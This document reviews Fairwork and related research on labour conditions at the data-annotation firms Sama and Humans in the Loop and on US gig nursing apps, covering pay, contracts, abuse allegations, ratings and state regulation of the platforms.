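Sama was the first company to receive a score under the AI principles. It specialises in data annotation, in which people label images, text or other data used to train AI systems. Leila Janah founded it as a non-profit in 2008 to practise impact sourcing, which means outsourcing work to centres that hire disadvantaged people, with the stated aim of reducing poverty. Sama later became a for-profit company. Its clients have included Google, Microsoft and Walmart, and it advertises an "ethical AI supply chain".

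James Muldoon, Cant, Graham and Ustek-Spilda tested that claim in *The poverty of ethical AI*, published online in December 2023. The article draws on fieldwork in April and May of that year at two centres in Nairobi, Kenya, and one in Gulu, Uganda, and includes 46 interviews with workers and managers. Sama arranged most of the interviews in its own meeting rooms, so the researchers also found current and former workers without the company's knowledge. Managers who took part in GPAI had invited the researchers to study Sama, but the company did not fund the research and had no veto over the ratings report.

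Sama said it paid a living wage. Its staff had calculated that wage at 27,469 Kenyan shillings a month for 2022, about $201, but one worker showed the researchers a payslip with a base salary of 23,805 shillings. In Uganda, the lowest-paid workers also reported base salaries below the company's figure. A senior manager said Sama treated the living wage as a benchmark and that everyone reached it once bonuses and benefits were included.

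Senior managers also said that most employees had yearly contracts, while most workers interviewed said theirs lasted one or three months. Between contracts, workers waited "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months, until Sama found them another project.

The workers worked ten-hour days, including an hour of breaks, while software recorded whether they were productive, idle or looking at another website. Those who missed their targets sometimes had to stay an extra hour without pay or come in for an unpaid shift on Saturday. Some were afraid to complain because a manager could let their contracts expire.

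The most serious allegations concerned the treatment of women. Interviewees said that male managers offered women jobs in return for sex and that some women felt they needed a relationship with a manager to keep their job. One worker said managers had put several of her colleagues on the bench shortly before they were due to give birth, to avoid paying maternity leave. The researchers held follow-up interviews on these issues, but their evidence cannot establish how common the abuse was.

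Sama also did some good. In a three-year randomised trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40 percent more on average than those who did not. Workers who had also worked at similar companies generally thought Sama was one of the better employers. Muldoon and colleagues did not study those companies systematically, but if the workers are right, conditions elsewhere may well be worse.

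### Can the market explain it?

Muldoon and colleagues blame market pressure for much of this. Clients can move annotation work to another country to save a little money, and investors expect a return. Sama therefore has an incentive to keep wages low and contracts short, especially as it can easily replace workers. Managers estimated that at any time there could be 40,000 applicants, 2,000 people who had completed the introductory course and 1,000 more on the bench. The same pressure may weaken the company's social mission. Some managers in Gulu preferred graduates because they learned faster, though impact sourcing is meant for people with fewer opportunities.

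Price competition explains the pay and contracts well, but it explains the sexual coercion less well. Insecure contracts gave managers power over women, but price competition did not require anyone to abuse that power. Sama also had some room to raise pay. After the researchers presented their preliminary findings in August 2023, it raised base salaries to its living wage from 1 September, with increases of up to 15 percent for about 4,000 workers. Muldoon and colleagues suggest that Sama's investors, who include a development fund and a pension fund, were willing to accept lower margins than most venture capitalists.

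Cant and colleagues report that the pay rise was one of 24 changes Sama made or promised. The company agreed to monitor overtime, make 12-month contracts the default in most cases and phase out its screen-monitoring software. It also started a campaign against harassment and created a way for women to report a pregnancy without telling their direct manager. Top managers said they had not known how common one-month contracts were. Sama's score rose from zero in August to five in December. It got no points for management because Fairwork wanted to see whether the promised reforms would work. It also got none for representation because the researchers did not find enough evidence that workers could organise and speak up freely.

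### The later ratings

Fairwork (2025) returned to Sama and gave it three out of ten. This time the company took part but refused access to its centres and did not approve a survey of its whole workforce. The researchers interviewed 32 workers found through unions, other contacts and social media. They could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 commitments. For example, it had matched contracts to the length of projects but had not made one-year contracts the default. Workers still reported unpaid overtime, bullying and waiting between projects without pay.

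The score may have fallen because Fairwork tightened its scoring rather than because conditions got worse. In 2023, Fairwork gave some points for promises, while in 2025 it counted only existing practices and promises that had led to concrete improvements. Sama also made or promised another 22 changes during the second assessment, including higher minimum salaries and pay for compulsory meetings. The stricter rule is better, since Sama could not show that it had kept all its earlier promises.

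The 2025 Sama report does not credit Ustek-Spilda as an author or team member. She also did not write the other recent assessment, in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025), which thanks her only for "earlier contributions" to the project. That assessment covers Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives annotation work to refugees and people in conflict zones, often through partner organisations. The company scored six out of ten after making 14 changes.

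The main problem was that Humans in the Loop knew too little about what happened at its partners. Its first audit found that bank fees, taxes and currency conversion could cost workers in some places up to 40 percent of their expected earnings. Humans in the Loop raised its minimum rate from four to five euros an hour and told partners to deduct no more than 10 percent for bank and conversion fees. There is little evidence from workers, only 19 survey responses and six interviews, and the researchers could not recruit workers from every partner.

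| Principle | Sama, 2023 | Sama, 2025 | Humans in the Loop, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Neither company earned a point for representation, although Cole and colleagues had considered collective bargaining crucial for putting ethical principles into practice. Humans in the Loop has an advisory board with a worker from each country, but some workers had never heard of it. Sama now has a policy recognising the right to join a union, but it has not recognised any independent body of workers. Some of its workers told Fairwork that they feared losing their jobs if they organised.

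## Nursing by app in the United States

Ustek-Spilda's work for Fairwork in the United States led her to study health care. She and Katie J. Wells, who had co-written a book on Uber in Washington, researched gig nursing platforms, which hospitals and care homes use to fill single shifts with nurses and nursing assistants. ShiftKey, Clipboard Health, CareRev and ShiftMed are among the best known. Registered nurses have a degree, while nursing assistants need only a month or two of training after high school.

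The research led to three reports: *Uber for Nursing* (Wells and Ustek-Spilda, 2024), a brief for the Roosevelt Institute; Fairwork's 2025 US ratings; and the AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing: Part II*, which the two wrote with the policy analyst Maya Pinto in April 2026. All three draw on some of the same interviews, so they are not independent evidence.

### One shift, from posting to rating

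Gig nursing platforms use software instead of a human manager to assign, price, monitor and evaluate work, a practice called algorithmic management. Before her first shift, a worker agrees to a background check and uploads her licence or certificate, vaccination records and test results, but nobody interviews her. When a care home posts a shift, she may see it on her phone. Another worker in the same city may see different shifts, or a different rate for the same shift.

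Workers on ShiftKey bid against each other. Aisha, a nursing assistant in Georgia, sees a suggested rate that is sometimes $23.25 an hour and sometimes $25.58. If she bids too many times, she has to accept the facility's default rate. Clipboard Health also runs five-minute auctions in which the lowest bid wins and the winner cannot cancel.

The software usually selects the worker and notifies both sides, though some hospitals choose the worker themselves. The hospital may still cancel the shift. Dana, a nurse in St. Louis who uses CareRev, wakes at five to find out whether it has. She gets nothing if the hospital cancels more than two hours before the start, and sometimes gets two to four hours' pay if it cancels later.

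At the facility, the worker clocks in on her phone, which also tracks her location. Some workers told Wells and Ustek-Spilda that they had lost pay because a weak signal kept them from logging in. After the shift, the platform pays her, and both the facility and the platform may rate her. ShiftMed's reliability score depends partly on how many shifts she completes and how early she cancels. A high score gives her earlier access to shifts, and a low one can get her suspended. Workers suspect that a low score also lowers the pay they are offered.

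The legal scholar Veena Dubal, a co-author of the Fairwork report, uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying workers different, constantly changing rates based on data about them. Wells and Ustek-Spilda suggest that platforms may set pay using what a nurse accepted before, how often she bids or even how much debt she has. They have evidence that pay differs, but not that these factors are the cause. On platforms with auctions, bidding alone could produce the difference. Workers would find it hard to check, since ShiftKey's contract bans them from using outside tools to study the app.

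A director at the Mercy hospital system gave a simpler explanation for variable pay, saying the software lets Mercy offer the most money where and when the need is greatest. That is a good reason to pay more for an unpopular night shift, but it does not explain why two nurses might get different rates for the same hours in the same hospital.

### What is left of the pay

ShiftKey charges workers a set of fees for every shift. Wells, Pinto and Ustek-Spilda give the 2026 amounts, applied here to an eight-hour shift at $23.25 an hour with immediate payment to a debit card.

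| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay for eight hours | $186.00 |
| "Safety fee" for background checks and similar costs | −$3.89 |
| Accident insurance | −$2.14 |
| Malpractice insurance | −$1.94 |
| Immediate payment (2 percent) | −$3.72 |
| Left after fees | $174.31 |

That is $21.79 an hour, about 6 percent less than the advertised rate. Unpaid time can reduce pay by more than that. ShiftKey advises workers to arrive early to find the supplies and meet the nurse on duty, but does not pay them for it. They also spend unpaid time bidding, updating their profiles and sending messages about errors in their pay. One unpaid hour per shift would lower this worker's pay to $19.37 an hour, before payroll taxes and the cost of uniforms. Employed nursing assistants averaged $18.33 an hour at the time of the 2024 brief, and most employed staff also get benefits.

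Wells and Ustek-Spilda report a much larger drop for Ashley, a nursing assistant who averaged $23 an hour on ShiftKey and took home roughly $13. But the fees they list, including the one for immediate payment, come to about $8 a shift, or $1 an hour over eight hours. They also mention payroll taxes, uniforms and unpaid time but give no amounts for Ashley, so the $13 may be right, but readers cannot check it. Unpaid time alone would explain the rest of the drop only if it exceeded five hours a shift.

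Fixed fees matter less to registered nurses. Those in the study averaged $59 an hour, compared with $45.42 for employed nurses, so some may well be better paid even after buying their own health insurance. Nursing assistants averaged $22, which leaves them much less money to cover these costs.

### Twenty-nine interviews

For the Roosevelt Institute brief, the researchers interviewed 15 registered nurses and 14 nursing assistants between November 2023 and September 2024. They recruited the participants on LinkedIn and through other participants, spoke to them online for about an hour and gave them a small payment. All but two were women, and their average age was 33.

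Fourteen of the 29 said they could not live on platform work alone, and 13 reported taking excessive risks with their own health or safety. Crystal, who uses ShiftMed in New York, often looked after 30 care home residents and brought her own thermometer and blood pressure cuff because some facilities had none.

Kristin, who worked through Clipboard Health in Oregon, was in such pain while moving a patient that someone called paramedics. They left without her because she could not get permission to go. By her account, Clipboard Health then refused to pay her for the shift because she had walked out, and suspended her for two weeks. The brief attributes the pain to a hernia, while Fairwork's report attributes it to appendicitis. Another time, she went to work with Covid-19 because she had found no way to cancel without losing attendance points and the facility refused to cancel for her.

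Workers also worried about patients because most facilities gave them no orientation. They might not know where the supplies were, how to open patient records or whom to ask for help. After a resident died at a Nebraska nursing home in 2024, inspectors found that staff working through ShiftKey had not properly completed a resuscitation checklist, and that ShiftKey gave no training in the home's procedures. The findings do not establish that the lack of training caused the death.

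Interviews like these can show how a rating system might lead a sick nurse to go to work, but not how often it happens. Wells and Ustek-Spilda acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their participants are typical, because nobody has reliable figures on this workforce. They also had no comparison group, which makes the findings on patient care especially hard to interpret. Crystal thought the facilities she went to relied on temporary workers because they were badly run. If so, the facilities cause some of the danger themselves, and they might have even fewer staff without the apps.

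### Flexibility and the nursing shortage

The platforms' main selling point is flexibility, and the researchers accept that many nurses want it. Nineteen of the 29 planned to keep using the apps because, overall, they liked the work. Many needed flexible hours to look after children, spouses or elderly relatives. Two said they would leave health care altogether if they could not work this way.

The platforms also present themselves as a solution to staff shortages. Wells and Ustek-Spilda object that the United States has more than 5 million licensed registered nurses but only about 3.3 million employed as nurses, with 187,000 openings. They argue that nurses are refusing to accept low pay, rigid schedules and unsafe workplaces. The numbers alone do not prove this, since some of the nurses who have left may have retired or not want to return. Their explanation also partly supports the companies'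 case, because if rigid schedules did drive nurses away, an app that lets them choose their shifts could bring some back.

Nurses do not have to be independent contractors to choose their shifts. Two platforms, ShiftMed and Gale Healthcare Solutions, employ their nurses and let them choose. CareRev's then chief executive said that becoming contractors empowers nurses, but contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage, overtime or sick pay from the platform. Employing nurses probably costs more, and Wells and Ustek-Spilda argue that companies that do so struggle to compete with those that avoid the expense.

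### Fairwork's US ratings

In March 2025, Fairwork published *When AI Eats the Manager* by Wells, Ustek-Spilda, Dubal and Mark Graham, who interviewed 79 workers and rated 11 platforms in ride-hailing, food delivery, elder care and nursing. ShiftMed scored two out of ten, with one point each for pay and contracts. Papa, which sends companions to older people's homes, scored one point for contracts. The other nine, including ShiftKey, Clipboard Health, CareRev and Uber, scored zero.

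ShiftMed earned its point for pay because it employs its workers, which gives them a legal right to the minimum wage. The other ten use contractors, and they scored zero for pay because evidence was missing, not because low pay was proven. The nursing assistants in the Roosevelt study averaged $22 an hour before costs, well above the federal minimum of $7.25.

Workers at ShiftMed still had problems despite being employees. One nursing assistant had just finished a 16-hour double shift when a supervisor told her to stay another four hours because nobody had come to relieve her. She called ShiftMed, which said the facility could require it. However, ShiftMed was the only one of the four nursing platforms that workers could easily reach by phone.

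Managers were involved in several of these stories, although the report's title suggests that software has replaced them. A supervisor kept the nursing assistant at work, and Kristin's facility refused to cancel her shift. The problem was often that the platform and the facility each had some control over the worker, but neither took responsibility for her.

Fairwork invited all the companies to comment on the report, and only Papa's response appears in it. Papa said that more than 99.8 percent of its visits took place without a "validated safety incident". That could mean nearly two incidents in every thousand visits, and the figure leaves out complaints that Papa did not validate. Fairwork welcomed Papa's identity checks and emergency support but wanted further improvements. One worker, who had arrived to find her client dead, said Papa asked her to wait for the paramedics and then paid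 her for only one hour.

In *New report reveals best and worst practices in the platform economy* (Ustek-Spilda, Graham and Wells, 2025), the press release for the ratings, Ustek-Spilda said that "now we are witnessing platformisation of everything" and that this had serious implications for the future of care as well as work. The model is spreading, though "everything" is an exaggeration. By April 2026, Clipboard Health's app also listed jobs for teachers, child care workers, janitors and chefs.

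### Are the platforms staffing agencies?

Staffing agencies supplied hospitals with temporary nurses long before apps existed. During the pandemic, critics accused them of overcharging and sending unvetted staff, and several states responded with stricter rules. Most of these rules require agencies to register, check workers' credentials and report what they charge and pay. Gig nursing platforms say they are a new kind of technology business and should be exempt from such rules.

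Wells, Pinto and Ustek-Spilda found that since 2022 at least 17 states had considered or adopted measures that define the platforms as something other than staffing agencies. Most of the measures were bills, but they also include a ballot initiative in California and rulemaking in Louisiana. The researchers list eight "additional" states where broader laws already exempt, or may exempt, platform work from some worker protections. Iowa, Louisiana and Tennessee are on both lists, so the lists cover 22 states in total.

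| State | What the measure does | Status, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Exempts platforms from all staffing agency rules | In effect |
| Iowa | Requires less reporting from platforms than from agencies | In effect |
| Tennessee | Counts platforms as agencies but lets them use contractors | In effect |
| Kansas | Defines workers as contractors but requires platforms to cover workplace injuries | Pending |
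| Ohio | Exempts platforms from minimum wage, overtime and other laws | Pending |
| Wisconsin | Exempts platforms from all state employment laws | Dead |
| New York | Applies staffing agency rules to platforms | In effect |

Of the seventeen states, five had a measure in effect by April 2026, nine had only pending ones, and three had only failed ones. The researchers describe these efforts as a deregulation campaign. That description fits Ohio and Wisconsin well, but Tennessee's law treats platforms as agencies, much as New York's does, and the Kansas bill would add a protection. The researchers identified lobbying by platforms in twelve of the states, but not in Colorado, which went furthest.

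The researchers accept that platforms differ from agencies. Platforms usually fill single shifts, while agencies often place nurses for weeks. Agencies also arrange interviews and help judge whether a nurse suits a facility, whereas platforms leave much of this to software and monitor workers more closely. These differences might justify extra rules on ratings and automated pay, but hardly fewer rules on credentials or injuries, which matter just as much when nurses book shifts through an app.

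### Wisconsin and New York

In Wisconsin, a state senator who sponsored the bill compared the platforms to an online bulletin board, where workers find shifts and the health care provider pays them. But ShiftKey and Clipboard Health arrange the pay themselves, and platforms generally also vet and score workers. A nurse cannot use the app to discuss the job with the facility or negotiate the rate, as she could if she had found the job on a bulletin board.

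Another sponsor, Rick Gundrum, told a state advisory council that most platform nurses have other full-time jobs and want to be contractors. He cited no studies. He may be partly right, since Aisha and Crystal both had full-time jobs elsewhere, but there are no figures to settle the question. When a union representative asked whether the platforms follow the same model as a staffing agency, Gundrum said that was correct.

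Unions and several insurance groups opposed the bill. A representative of more than 500 long-term care facilities testified that it was hard to make sure platform workers had the right training, and that poor work had got some facilities into trouble with regulators. His testimony is notable because facilities like these are the platforms' customers. The bill died when the legislative session ended.

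A union leader also warned that hospitals would replace permanent staff with gig workers. At a hearing in Rhode Island, Clipboard Health's lobbyist said, "We do not want to replace jobs." One nursing assistant in Wisconsin said she had turned to platform work after a hospital cut her hours, but the researchers have no figures on how common this is.

They offer New York as the alternative. A law passed there in 2025 requires platforms to register every year, like other staffing agencies, and does not define their workers as contractors. Clipboard Health, Nursa and Kare had all lobbied in New York but were not operating there after the law took effect. If the law drove them out, some nurses lost a source of flexible work.

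The researchers cite New York as an example but make few other specific recommendations. In the earlier brief, Wells and Ustek-Spilda asked lawmakers to regulate gig nursing and wanted nurses to have a say in the design and use of workplace technology. New York's law may also help with the lack of information, because it requires quarterly reports on how many people the platforms engage and what they earn in each type of job. Neither Gundrum nor his critics could give these figures for Wisconsin.
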